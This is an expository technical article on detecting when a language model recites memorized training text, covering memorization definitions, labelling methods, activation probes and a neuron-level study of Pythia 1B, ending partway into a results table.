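# Detecting recitation of memorized text from a language model's hidden states and attention patterns

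## What recitation is, and what can be read from a model while it generates

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Most of its output is not an exact copy of existing text, but sometimes it recites, reproducing a passage of its training data word for word. Researchers have looked for signs of recitation in the numbers a model computes before producing each word, hoping to detect it as it happens.

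A language model might continue "Four score and seven years ago" with the rest of the Gettysburg Address, or the first line of a common software licence with all the remaining clauses. The same model might also write a new speech in Lincoln's style. Both speeches are fluent, and the model may assign high probability to its next word in both. A reader who didn't know the original could not tell which speech was copied. Even a reader who knew it could not tell from the text whether the model's computation differed between the two.

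*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) compares the hidden states of Pythia 1B, a small open model, on the opening of the Gettysburg Address and on a matched control, a speech of the same style and length that the model had not memorized. One value in the tenth layer stayed below about −1.3 on Lincoln's words and above it on the other speech. Slonski had picked that value because it separated a hundred memorized texts from similar unmemorized ones, so this pair illustrates the separation but does not test it. The model was also reading both speeches, not generating them.

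Developers have practical reasons to want such a signal. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending copyright suits over generative AI, a growing number of them about outputs that match a protected work. In November 2025 a Munich court held that reproducing song lyrics in ChatGPT's outputs was an infringement. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to technical safeguards against infringing copies of training content, according to Communia (2025), a copyright policy association. Models can also expose personal data, which *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists among the main risks of memorization. Memorization can also inflate test scores. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model the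 company tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem statement for some of the benchmark's software bugs.

An alternative to examining a model's internal states is to search the training data for each output. Anyone who has the data and can index it can then determine conclusively whether an output contains exact matches. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, did this for OLMo 3, whose training data is public. The index required 52 terabytes of storage and 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time. An internal detector would not need an index once it was running, but its builders would still need a similar search to know which of their examples were recitations.

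### How a transformer produces a token

The models in this literature are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("giraffe" may become "gira" and "ffe"). It replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector at each position. If we leave out a rescaling step, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their account, the rule is

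h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention module and m(ℓ) the output of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. The vector h(ℓ) is the token's hidden state at that layer. The running sum that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream, and because each module only adds to it, what an early layer contributes can persist to the end. Hidden states are the usual raw material for a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model itself stays unchanged.

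Attention moves information between positions. Each module contains several heads that work in parallel. At the current position t, a head computes a query vector q, compares it with a key vector k at every position i up to t, and converts the comparisons into weights:

A(t,i) = exp(q(t)·k(i)/√d) / Σ exp(q(t)·k(j)/√d)

with the sum running over all positions j up to t, and d the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they form a distribution over the tokens so far, and one can ask how concentrated it is. Attention entropy measures exactly that. It is low when a head puts nearly all its weight on a few tokens and high when the weight is spread thin. Attention-based detectors use these weights and leave aside the content that the head carries across.

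The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that typically expands it into a much longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to its original size. The entries of the long middle list are the MLP activations, and researchers often call each one a neuron. The Gettysburg comparison used the value of neuron 6181. Slonski focused on MLP activations because the share that distinguished memorized tokens from others was larger than for any other kind of activation in the model. Classifiers that take MLP activations as input are also probes, applied at a different place in the model.

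After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final hidden state at position t into one number per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state of a middle layer to show what the model would predict if the computation stopped there. Detectors built on the logit lens track how the prediction develops from layer to layer. An output-probability baseline uses only the final probabilities. It might use the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, or the entropy of the whole distribution. This baseline takes little compute, and an internal detector has to outperform it. One reason to think a detector can is that the loss can be as close to zero on a stock phrase as on a memorized speech.

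A separate rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output (small hardware differences aside). Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs". At each step one token had a very high probability, and greedy decoding wrote out text from the first Harry Potter book. The chosen token is added to the input and the process repeats. Everything described above exists for position t before token t+1 appears, so detection is possible during generation.

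### Memorized, extractable, recited

Anyone with a model's weights and training data can test for memorization under the standard definition. An n-token sequence from the training data is (n,k)-memorized if the model, given the first k tokens, produces the remaining n−k exactly under greedy decoding. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) states this definition and takes the idea from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). In the 2022 paper's example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model produces the digits when given "My phone number is".

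Whether a passage counts as memorized under an exact-completion test depends on the lengths of the prefix and the continuation. A longer prefix makes an exact completion more likely, so a passage can fail with ten tokens of context and pass with fifty. A single wrong token disqualifies the sequence, even near the end, and researchers disagree about how well the test separates memorized text from text that is merely predictable.

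Greedy decoding can reproduce a text that sampling rarely would, because the probability of sampling a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose each of fifty remaining tokens is the model's first choice, with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding reproduces all fifty, but sampling does so only about once in two hundred attempts. If the probability is 0.99, sampling succeeds about six times in ten. This matters for a monitor because (n,k)-memorization, a property of a model and a text, doesn't determine whether recitation occurs in a particular run. A run can also enter a memorized passage and leave it after a dozen words.

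Membership inference, one of three questions that get confused here, asks whether a given text was in the training data. Many methods compute the model's loss on the text and treat an unusually low value as a sign that it was. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK* that a successful attack shows that the model has memorized something about the text, but not what it has memorized.

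A text is extractable if someone can make the model produce it. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, use "extraction" only when a user sets out to obtain the copy, and "regurgitation" for any exact or near-exact copy in the output, whether or not the user wanted one. Recitation is word-for-word regurgitation.

A recitation detector has to determine whether the text a model is currently generating is a copy of memorized text. It has no candidate passage to check against, and it does not consider the user's intentions.

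The answers can differ in practice. A text can be in the training data without any known prompt that makes the model reproduce it, and a model that can reproduce a novel may be generating something unrelated. Barmina and colleagues gave three models the first fifty tokens of randomly chosen training documents. Between 9.0% and 13.6% of the continuations contained a stretch of at least fifty tokens found somewhere in the training data, but only 1.0% to 2.2% reproduced the document's true continuation. Most of the long copies came from other documents, so an extraction test that compared each output only with the document that supplied its prompt would have missed them.

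Word-for-word output is not proof of memorization either. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages given in the prompt, 3,000 from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. It repeated both kinds at the same rate. A search of the training data would flag the first 3,000 as recitations, even though the model was copying them from the prompt and didn't need to have memorized them. An internal detector could make the same mistake, but it might also be able to distinguish the two cases, because copying from the prompt and recalling from the weights may leave different traces. Slonski treats repetition as a distinct mechanism and trains a separate probe for it.

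### The detection problem

Let x_1, …, x_t be the tokens so far, including the prompt, and let I_t be everything the model has computed from them: hidden states, attention weights, MLP activations, and output probabilities. A detector consists of a function g, which computes a score s_t = g(I_t), and a threshold τ. It raises an alarm at the first position where s_t > τ.

The problem is difficult because I_t contains nothing from after position t. An experiment that averages scores over a finished passage drops this constraint, so it can show that recitation leaves a trace, but not that the trace appears early enough to be useful. Whether an alarm is early depends on the onset, the position of the first recited token. An alarm before the onset warns of recitation before it starts. If the alarm comes twenty tokens after the onset, the system has already released twenty tokens of the passage,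 unless it holds its output back.

Grading a detector requires a correct label for each token, either recited or not. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) sets up the task this way and scores predictions by the share of tokens labeled correctly and by a much stricter measure, the share of sequences in which every token is labeled correctly.

The most common summary metric for a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen example of recited text a higher score than a randomly chosen example of novel text, which the model generates or reads without having memorized it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide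 to how one would behave in use.

Judging a detector at a chosen threshold requires its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless responses on which it fires) and the share of recitations it catches. If the scores of recited and novel text follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of the recitations at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A detector's false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per token or per response. If errors were independent, a detector that fires wrongly on one token in a thousand would do so at least once in 39% of 500-token responses. Scores at neighbouring tokens tend to move together, so the real figure would be lower, but the per-token rate would still understate how often users see a response with a false alarm.

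The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common recitation is. With everyday sentences as prompts, Barmina and colleagues found stretches of fifty or more training tokens in only 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs. Suppose the rate is 0.5%, and a detector catches 90% of recitations with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 10,000 responses, it would flag 45 recitations and about 100 harmless texts, so more than two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Without a prompt, 41.4% of OLMo 3's outputs contained such a stretch, mostly coding exercises and other code. At that rate, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. These were base models, not yet trained as chat assistants, and a deployed assistant could recite more or less often.

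## How text is labelled as memorized or novel

Researchers build a recitation detector by collecting examples of recited and novel text, recording the model's hidden states and attention patterns on each, and fitting a function that separates the two groups. The function may rely on any consistent difference between the groups, even one unrelated to memorization. If the recited examples are Bible verses and the novel ones are blog posts, a detector that responds to archaic English can score almost perfectly, and a test set built the same way won't reveal the mistake.

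The membership inference benchmark WikiMIA labelled Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cutoff as members of the training data and later articles as non-members. According to *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), later analyses found that the articles contained time cues that revealed their labels. On a random split of one model's data, which has no such cues, most membership inference methods did little better than guessing.

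Labels for a recitation detector must correctly identify which text the model has memorized, and the memorized and novel texts must otherwise be alike. Most labelling methods meet only one of these requirements.

### Famous texts, exact copies and low loss

The easiest method is to pick texts that any model must have seen many times, such as the Gettysburg Address, and to write or find a matched control for each. This requires no access to the training data. But famous texts tend to be old and formal, and the web is full of commentary on them, so a control can match a text's style and length and still differ in how familiar its subject is to the model. Slonski used such texts to pick a neuron and then used that neuron to label more texts, which could carry errors from this mismatch into the new labels.

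The test behind (n,k)-memorization checks whether a model exactly reproduces a passage after being given a prefix. It can label millions of passages automatically, but its main error is to count predictable text as memorized. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that can count from 1 to 1000 without ever having seen that exact list. A detector trained on passages mislabelled in this way may learn to recognise predictable text instead of memorized text.

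Overlap scores, unlike the exact test, tolerate a few wrong tokens. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both the output and the original in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the original. A fifty-word copy with one word changed scores 0.98. Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. A monitor that works token by token has to distinguish an output that copies half the passage and then continues with new text from one that loosely paraphrases the whole, but both could score 0.5.

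Loss-based labelling counts a text as memorized if the model's average loss on it falls below a fixed threshold. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with artificial languages, using explicit grammar rules to control how predictable the strings were. They trained Mistral-7B on each language and set the threshold at 0.2. When the model had learned the language best, none of the training strings counted as memorized in an unpredictable language and nearly all did in a predictable one. Loss labels are also circular for building a detector, because a probe trained on them learns to estimate a number that the output-probability baseline already provides.

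A label that is correct for a passage can be wrong for some of its tokens. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that a model draws heavily on its general language ability when it generates a memorized sequence. If so, labelling every token of a speech as "recited" mislabels many words that the model would have predicted without having memorized the speech.

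### Completing text that was not in the training data

A long word-for-word completion may not prove that the passage was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every training document. In 151,598 cases the model produced the next 25 tokens exactly. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

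The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. The researchers found near-duplicates in the training data for every such sequence they looked up. One was from a genealogy site, on a page with questions about where the Irish McSweeney family came from and what its crest looks like. The site has the same questions for other surnames, so the template stays in the training data when one page is deleted.

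A stricter filter removed any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. This deleted about 31% of the training data, but the retrained model still completed about 1% of the sequences. Most of those were patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The study found no case in which a model had produced a deleted passage through anything like creative generalization. Liu (2025) still treats a completion as strong evidence that the text, or something very close to it, was in the data, in the slides for the work, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* Choosing a detector's positive examples by exact completion is a problem because it mixes famous quotations, page templates and number patterns, which a model may not all produce in the same way.

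A search of the training data can also mislabel memorized text as novel. Liu and colleagues took a recent text that their models had not seen, created up to 2,000 versions with some of the tokens replaced by random ones, and further trained the models on only those versions. A model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original exactly, even when half the tokens had been replaced. A search for exact copies would label that output novel because the training data contained only altered versions of the memorized passage.

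### Comparing models trained with and without a text

*Counterfactual memorization* is a measure of how much a model's performance on a text depends on having trained on it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the score of a training document x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

where S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model that results from training on S, and M is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly. The score is the average accuracy of models that saw the document minus the average accuracy of models that didn't. Zhang and colleagues estimated it by training 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. This gave them about 100 models that had seen any given document and 300 that had not.

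An old press report in capital letters scored 0.65 on the measure. A stock-market notice scored 0.04 because its wording recurs in other notices with different company names and prices, and a model could learn the wording from those. The measure thus keeps predictable and templated text from being labelled as memorized, as its designers intended.

Counterfactual memorization excludes too much memorized text to provide good labels for a recitation detector. If thousands of web pages contain the Gettysburg Address, leaving one of them out of training changes almost nothing, so the speech scores near zero even though every model may recite it. Zhang and colleagues found that scores fell as the number of duplicates rose. Labels based on this score would therefore mark some of the passages that models are most likely to recite as not memorized.

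Ghosh and colleagues propose a stricter variant, *contextual memorization*. They compare an English speaker and a German speaker who have both learned a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker relies less on rote memory because they could have guessed many of the words. To test a model, they train it on data with all copies of a string removed and record the lowest loss the string reaches, L_out. The string counts as memorized once its loss in normal training, L_in, falls below L_out, and its score is (L_out − L_in)/L_out.

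The choice of measure can reverse the order in which strings count as memorized. In one experiment, Ghosh and colleagues followed three strings of different frequencies. With a fixed loss threshold, the most frequent string was the first to count as memorized, in the sixth pass through the data, and the rarest was the last, in the twelfth. The counterfactual and contextual measures gave the opposite order. A frequent string shares more of its structure with the rest of the data, so the model predicts it well without having seen it and takes longer to improve on that prediction.

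### Correcting for common text without retraining

Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a large commercial model to label its outputs. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, offer a substitute that needs only the finished model and a sample of its training data. They split a training sequence into a prefix p and a suffix s, and count it as *prior-aware memorized* if it meets two conditions:

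P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

P(s | p) is the probability that the model continues the prefix with exactly that suffix. P(s) is the average probability of the same suffix after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. The researchers estimated it from 5,000 such prefixes. The first condition requires the model to be reasonably likely to produce the suffix, and the second requires that likelihood to depend on this particular prefix. In their example, a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" may do so because John Doe is a common placeholder name.

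To compare the ratio with counterfactual memorization, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and chose 50 sequences that end in a name. The names ranged from "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times, to "Starlicide", which occurs once. They then retrained the model without each sequence in turn. The two scores had a correlation of 0.71, which leaves about half of the variance unexplained. The test covered only short names in one small model.

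The researchers then applied the metric to two families of open models, Llama and OPT. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that would count as memorized by P(s | p) alone failed the second condition. Tiwari and colleagues class these sequences as statistically common. Even among passages known to occur only once in the training data, about 40% failed.

The 90% figure comes from four-token suffixes that are all names. Completing "special prosecutor" with "Leon Jaworski" is closer to what *FictionalQA* (2025) calls factual memorization, in which a model has retained the content of a training document but not necessarily its wording. The result is weaker evidence about whole paragraphs.

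The threshold n also matters a great deal. Tiwari and colleagues set it to the average ratio for stock phrases such as "I look forward to hearing from you soon", each cut in half. The second half of a stock phrase depends strongly on the first, so this threshold is high. The count of memorized names held steady until they lowered n by more than half. The scores they print may also be on a different scale from the formula. The Jaworski example has a ratio of 3.0, which, read literally, would make the name only three times as likely after "special prosecutor" as after an average piece of web text, and that is hard to believe. The finding is good evidence that exact-completion labels include a lot of common text, but the percentages are less certain.

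### Planted passages

Researchers who train their own models can control the training data. Wei and colleagues built Hubble, a set of paired open models. Both models in a pair train on the same large English corpus, but the researchers inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts into the data for one of them. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, after removing documents from the corpus that already matched an inserted text. The main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and train on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

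This design solves WikiMIA's problem because passages inserted 256 times and passages inserted zero times come from the same pool, so they differ in style, date or subject only by chance. For some texts, Wei and colleagues inserted one of two paraphrases into the data and left the other out as a control with the same meaning. If the untouched model of the pair completes a passage as well as its partner does, the passage is predictable, and a researcher can drop it from the positives.

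Even when a text is known to have been in the training data, the model may not have memorized it. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, loss separated book passages inserted once from those never inserted with an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. The AUROC rose to 0.73 for passages inserted 16 times and 0.996 for those inserted 64 times. Wei and colleagues also found that the final model had not retained texts inserted only during the first quarter of training. If researchers labelled every inserted passage as memorized, the detector's training set would include many texts the model had forgotten or never learned, and even a perfect detector would appear to fail on them.

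Hubble also shows that whether a passage counts as memorized depends on the measure. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a significantly lower loss on Wikipedia passages inserted four times than on passages it had not seen, but a test of exact reproduction found no difference until 16 insertions. The models are small by current standards, and a passage inserted 256 times in identical form may leave a different trace from a famous text that people quote in fragments, misquote and discuss online.

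### Three measures of the same secrets

A *canary* is a made-up secret that researchers plant in training data to see whether the model memorizes it. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (Fan, Zhuang and Li, 2026), "probe" means a measure computed from the model's outputs. None of the study's probes uses hidden states, so its results apply to labels rather than to probes in the usual sense.

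Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles text and images, until it could reproduce 20 text canaries without error. Each canary consisted of a fixed ten-token introduction, a short marker, and a secret made of 13 tokens of random characters. They then trained the model further on unrelated material. After this, they measured the average loss over the first 20 tokens, the average loss over the secret alone, and the share of canaries that greedy decoding still reproduced exactly.

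After further training on tasks about computer screens, the loss over the first 20 tokens had hardly changed, but exact reproduction had fallen from 100% to 88%. The damage was almost entirely on the last token of the secret, which lies outside the 20-token window. After training on refusals of harmful requests, the loss over the window rose by 0.015, which could be mistaken for forgetting. But about 99% of that rise was on the fixed introduction, and the model still reproduced every secret. For image canaries on which the model had trained only briefly, the loss over the window fell while the loss on the secret rose slightly, and the model could not reproduce any canary before or after.

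The researchers picked these cases from 34 conditions after running the experiment, the shifts are small, and two smaller models did not show the same three patterns. The study therefore can't establish how often the measures disagree. It does show that an average over a window can miss a change in the secret or register a change somewhere else. Testing for exact reproduction with greedy decoding can also miss text that the model is still able to produce. In the condition where exact reproduction fell to 88%, greedy decoding failed in 7 of 60 trials, but only 2 of the 60 still failed when the researchers added 15 sampled attempts per trial.

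### Three texts under five definitions

Suppose a model has trained on a list of the numbers from 1 to 100, the opening of a software licence that occurs in thousands of files, and a seven-digit phone number that occurs many times in a single document. Given the first half of the list or the licence, or the words before the phone number, greedy decoding produces the rest exactly. The model gives each token of the list and the licence a probability of 0.99, and each digit of the phone number a probability of 0.6.

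| Labelling method | Counting | Licence | Phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reproduction after a prefix | memorized | memorized | memorized |
| Average loss below 0.2 | memorized | memorized | novel |
| Counterfactual score, one document left out (Zhang and colleagues) | novel | novel | memorized |
| Prior-aware ratio above 1,000 (Tiwari and colleagues) | memorized | memorized | memorized |
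| Retraining without the text and its close copies (Liu and colleagues) | novel | memorized | memorized |

The phone number fails the loss test because the model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.6, which is a loss of 0.51. Greedy decoding still reproduces the number, since it picks the most probable digit at each step. The number's counterfactual score is about 0.9 because a model that had never seen it would guess only one digit in ten correctly. The licence's score is near zero because thousands of other copies remain in the training data.

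The prior-aware ratio corrects for suffixes that are common everywhere, but not for suffixes that follow from their prefix by a rule. The numbers from 51 to 100 are very unlikely after random text and almost certain after the numbers from 1 to 50, so the ratio is very large (the threshold of 1,000 is only illustrative). The licence passes for a similar reason. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that their metric can filter out generic boilerplate, but their high-scoring examples include companies' terms and conditions.

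Planting text in the corpus would work only for the phone number, because a list of numbers or a standard licence would have many accidental matches there. Wei and colleagues dropped short texts that had this problem.

A recitation monitor should flag the licence and the phone number but not the counting. In this example, only training a whole new model without the text and its close copies gives those labels. It takes less compute to check whether a second model, trained on different data, also completes the passage. Liu and colleagues used such models as a rough test for patterns. This check would remove the counting from the positives, but it would probably remove the licence too, because any model trained on a large sample of the web has probably memorized it.

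## Classifiers trained on activations

Training a probe is quick once a researcher has labelled text and recorded the model's activations on it. Running one also takes little compute, because it uses activations that the model already computes while generating text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses linear probes to detect answers that their source document does not support, and reports that they add less than half a millisecond per answer.

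### Building a probe

The simplest probe is linear:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector at one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts the sum w·h + b to a value p between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the token belongs to recited text. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and p rises as h moves further along it.

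A two-layer probe inserts another step:

p = σ(v·ReLU(Wh + c) + b)

The matrix W mixes the entries of h, c shifts the results, ReLU sets any negative ones to zero, and v weights what remains. Such a probe can learn rules that a linear one can't, such as responding when exactly one of two features is present. But its high scores are harder to interpret, because a linear probe recovers only what the hidden state already encodes along some direction, while a probe with more layers may compute the answer itself, according to *Grounding Probes*. Someone who only wants a working monitor may not care whether the model or the probe computes the answer, but the difference matters a great deal for the claim that the model has an internal marker of recitation.

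Training adjusts the probe's numbers to reduce the binary cross-entropy, averaged over the labelled tokens:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for a recited token and 0 for a novel one. For a recited token, an output of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, while an output of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the total loss. When one class is rarer, researchers usually give its tokens more weight, because otherwise the probe could reach a low loss by predicting the more common class for nearly every token.

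A probe can also fit meaningless labels. The hidden states of Pythia 1B have 2,048 entries, and a linear probe with that many weights can almost always separate two thousand vectors perfectly, even if the labels are random. More tokens help less if they come from the same few texts, because neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states. *Grounding Probes* limits the problem by first compressing the hidden states to a small number of leading directions, so the probe has fewer weights to fit.

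There is no agreed rule for choosing the layer. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) defaults to a layer 95% of the way up the stack, on the grounds that later layers hold more abstract information. Slonski trained a separate probe at every layer and compared them. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a probe on a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers, learning the layer weights together with w and b. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the weights peaked at layer 19 or layer 14, depending on which token the probe read. Probes restricted to the final layer scored 5 to 9 points lower across the three models tested, so the 95% rule is not a safe default.

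The choice of token matters because a hidden state serves mainly to predict what comes next. After "gira" the model only has to finish the word "giraffe", which it can do whether or not it has memorized the sentence. Slonski therefore used only the last token of each word. Brink and colleagues used the first token of an answer or the last token of the name in it. *Grounding Probes* averages over all the tokens of a response, which gives a steadier signal but can't be used to interrupt a response halfway.

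### Neurons and probes in Pythia 1B

Patel and Wang (2024) reported in *Preventing Memorized Completions Through White-Box Filtering* that probes can detect regurgitated training data. Slonski later looked for the signal in individual neurons. His December 2024 study covers only Pythia 1B, a 16-layer model that was small even at the time.

Slonski began with 100 memorized texts, including speeches, Bible passages, licences, nursery rhymes and song lyrics, tested each by hand, and kept those where the model gave very high probability to the correct next words. Slonski then labelled the tokens of these texts and their matched controls by hand, leaving out any part of a famous text that the model had not memorized. Each sample contributed at most 100 tokens, so that a long document like the US Constitution could not dominate the dataset. The final dataset had 10,000 tokens, half memorized and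 half novel.

For every activation in the model, Slonski measured how far apart the two groups were with Cohen's d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD_pooled

SD_pooled = √[((n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

M₁ and M₂ are the activation's mean values on memorized and novel tokens, SD₁ and SD₂ are its standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens. A d of 2 means the group means are two typical spreads apart. Slonski counted an activation as an effective separator if d was at least 1, a lenient threshold. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier can get at most 69% of tokens right when d is 1, and needs a d of about 4.7 to get 99% right.

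Neuron 6181 in the MLP of layer 10 reached 99%, but Slonski describes no separate test set for that figure, and the neuron was the best of roughly 130,000 in the model's MLPs. Even with that many candidates, chance alone is unlikely to produce a neuron that separates 200 texts so well. A more serious possibility is that the neuron tracks some systematic difference between the two sets of texts other than memorization. The sets certainly differ in how confidently the model predicts them, because Slonski chose the memorized texts on that basis. Any neuron that tracks confidence would therefore separate them from the controls.

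In Pythia 1B, entry 1668 of the residual stream falls as the model assigns a higher probability to its top prediction, with a correlation of about −0.7 at layer 13. This entry separates memorized from novel tokens well, but it also responds to repeated text and factual recall. To avoid such activations when choosing a neuron for labelling, Slonski added examples of repetition, factual recall and simple patterns, all labelled as not memorized. Neuron 1857 in the MLP of layer 10 then gave the most reliable labels.

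Slonski then ran the model over 200,000 documents from SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly web text, excluding code. Slonski labeled a run of ten or more tokens as memorized if neuron 1857 stayed on the memorized side of its threshold throughout, and as novel if it stayed on the other side. Sequences that the neuron marked as memorized but that had an average loss above 2 were saved separately. This yielded a million memorized tokens and a million novel ones. Linear and two-layer probes trained on these tokens classified them with 99.9% accuracy, and accuracy was already very high at layer 3.

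### What the 99.9% measures

The labels came from a neuron of the same model, so the 99.9% measures agreement with neuron 1857. It would equal the accuracy at detecting memorized text only if the neuron made no mistakes. From layer 10 onwards, some agreement is almost guaranteed because the MLP adds each neuron's value, multiplied by a fixed vector, to the residual stream, and a probe on a later hidden state can partly recover it. This does not explain the high accuracy at layer 3, before the neuron has computed anything. The hidden state there must already contain information that predicts the neuron's later value, though that information could be about genre.

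The ten-token rule also made the task easier by excluding tokens where the neuron's activation stayed near its threshold or crossed it every few words. If the neuron takes several tokens to respond after a recitation begins, the rule excludes those tokens too. A monitor has to score all of these tokens, and the ones near the start of a recitation matter most.

Slonski also points out that a probe could score well by recognising the kind of document, because the memorized tokens came largely from books, speeches, licences and disclaimers, while the novel ones could come from anywhere. Slonski therefore tested the two-layer probe on curated memorized and novel samples from the same kinds of document, and accuracy stayed near 100%. This is the study's best evidence that the probe detects more than genre, but it would be stronger if Slonski had said whether the curated samples were different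 from the hundred pairs used to find the candidate neurons.

Memorized passages should have low loss, so Slonski read 1,000 of the high-loss sequences that the probe had classified as memorized to find out why. In 79.2% of them, the text was mostly memorized but contained a few surprising tokens, typically a new name in a web template. Another 10.6% were calls to action such as "Click here to…" and 7.4% were disclaimers. Slonski counts both groups, 18% in total, as mistakes. The remaining 2.8% had no clear explanation. The neurons that separate memorized from novel text had misclassified the same sequences, so the probe had learned their errors.

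None of these percentages is a false-alarm rate, because the review covered only positives with high loss. Predictable text that the model never memorized, such as a count from 1 to 100, has low loss, so it would not have been among the positives reviewed. Slonski also looked through low-loss sequences that the probes had not flagged and found no overlooked recitations, but that does not test for false alarms. The study does not establish how often the probe flags text that is merely easy to predict.

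Slonski's remedy for the calls to action was a second probe with graded labels. Novel tokens kept the label 0, and each memorized token got

label = (1 − min(loss, 2)/2)²

A memorized token with a loss of 0.1 gets a label of 0.90, one with a loss of 1 gets 0.25, and one with a loss of 2 or more gets 0. With the new probe, the average score on the misclassified tokens fell from 0.91 to 0.27, while the average on correctly flagged tokens fell only from 0.94 to 0.82. The probe also gave intermediate scores to loosely memorized text, where the model might assign "provide" a probability of 80% and "supply" 10%.

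The gain may be smaller in a live monitor, where the model generates the text itself. Loss on a memorized template is high when the model reads a name to which it had assigned low probability. During generation, the model picks the name, and greedy decoding always selects the token with the lowest loss. The graded labels also bring back some of the circularity of loss-based labelling.

Later researchers have found labels that do not depend on a neuron. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, score each token by how much more probable it is under the target model than under a reference model that has seen less of the text:

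ω(t) = log p_target(x_t | earlier tokens) − log p_ref(x_t | earlier tokens)

In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models give "is" a high probability, so its score is near zero, while the digits score high if only the target model has learned them. In a test with Pythia models, these scores identified the tokens that a model predicts much better because it was trained on the sequence, with an AUROC of 0.95. The target model's confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.48. Zhang, Shang and Li use the scores to build probes that determine where to apply a correction during generation, and they warn that a high score does not prove that a token is memorized. These labels also differ from Slonski's. For a Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems, runs of tokens with a positive score averaged 1.64 tokens, so few would be long enough to meet a ten-token rule. A recitation monitor needs to mark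 the whole passage, but these labels mark only the words where memorization affected the prediction.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, extended the finding beyond Pythia 1B to models up to Mistral-7B. They found a signal that carries over to memorized texts the probe wasn't trained on. They also showed that a probe trained on a single pair of texts can score perfectly just by reading the tokens.

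### Context that changes the score

Slonski also tried to fool the probe by changing the text before a speech. The scores below run from 0 (novel) to 100 (memorized) and are averages over the first 20 usable tokens of each speech.

| Speech scored | Text placed before it | Layer 3 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
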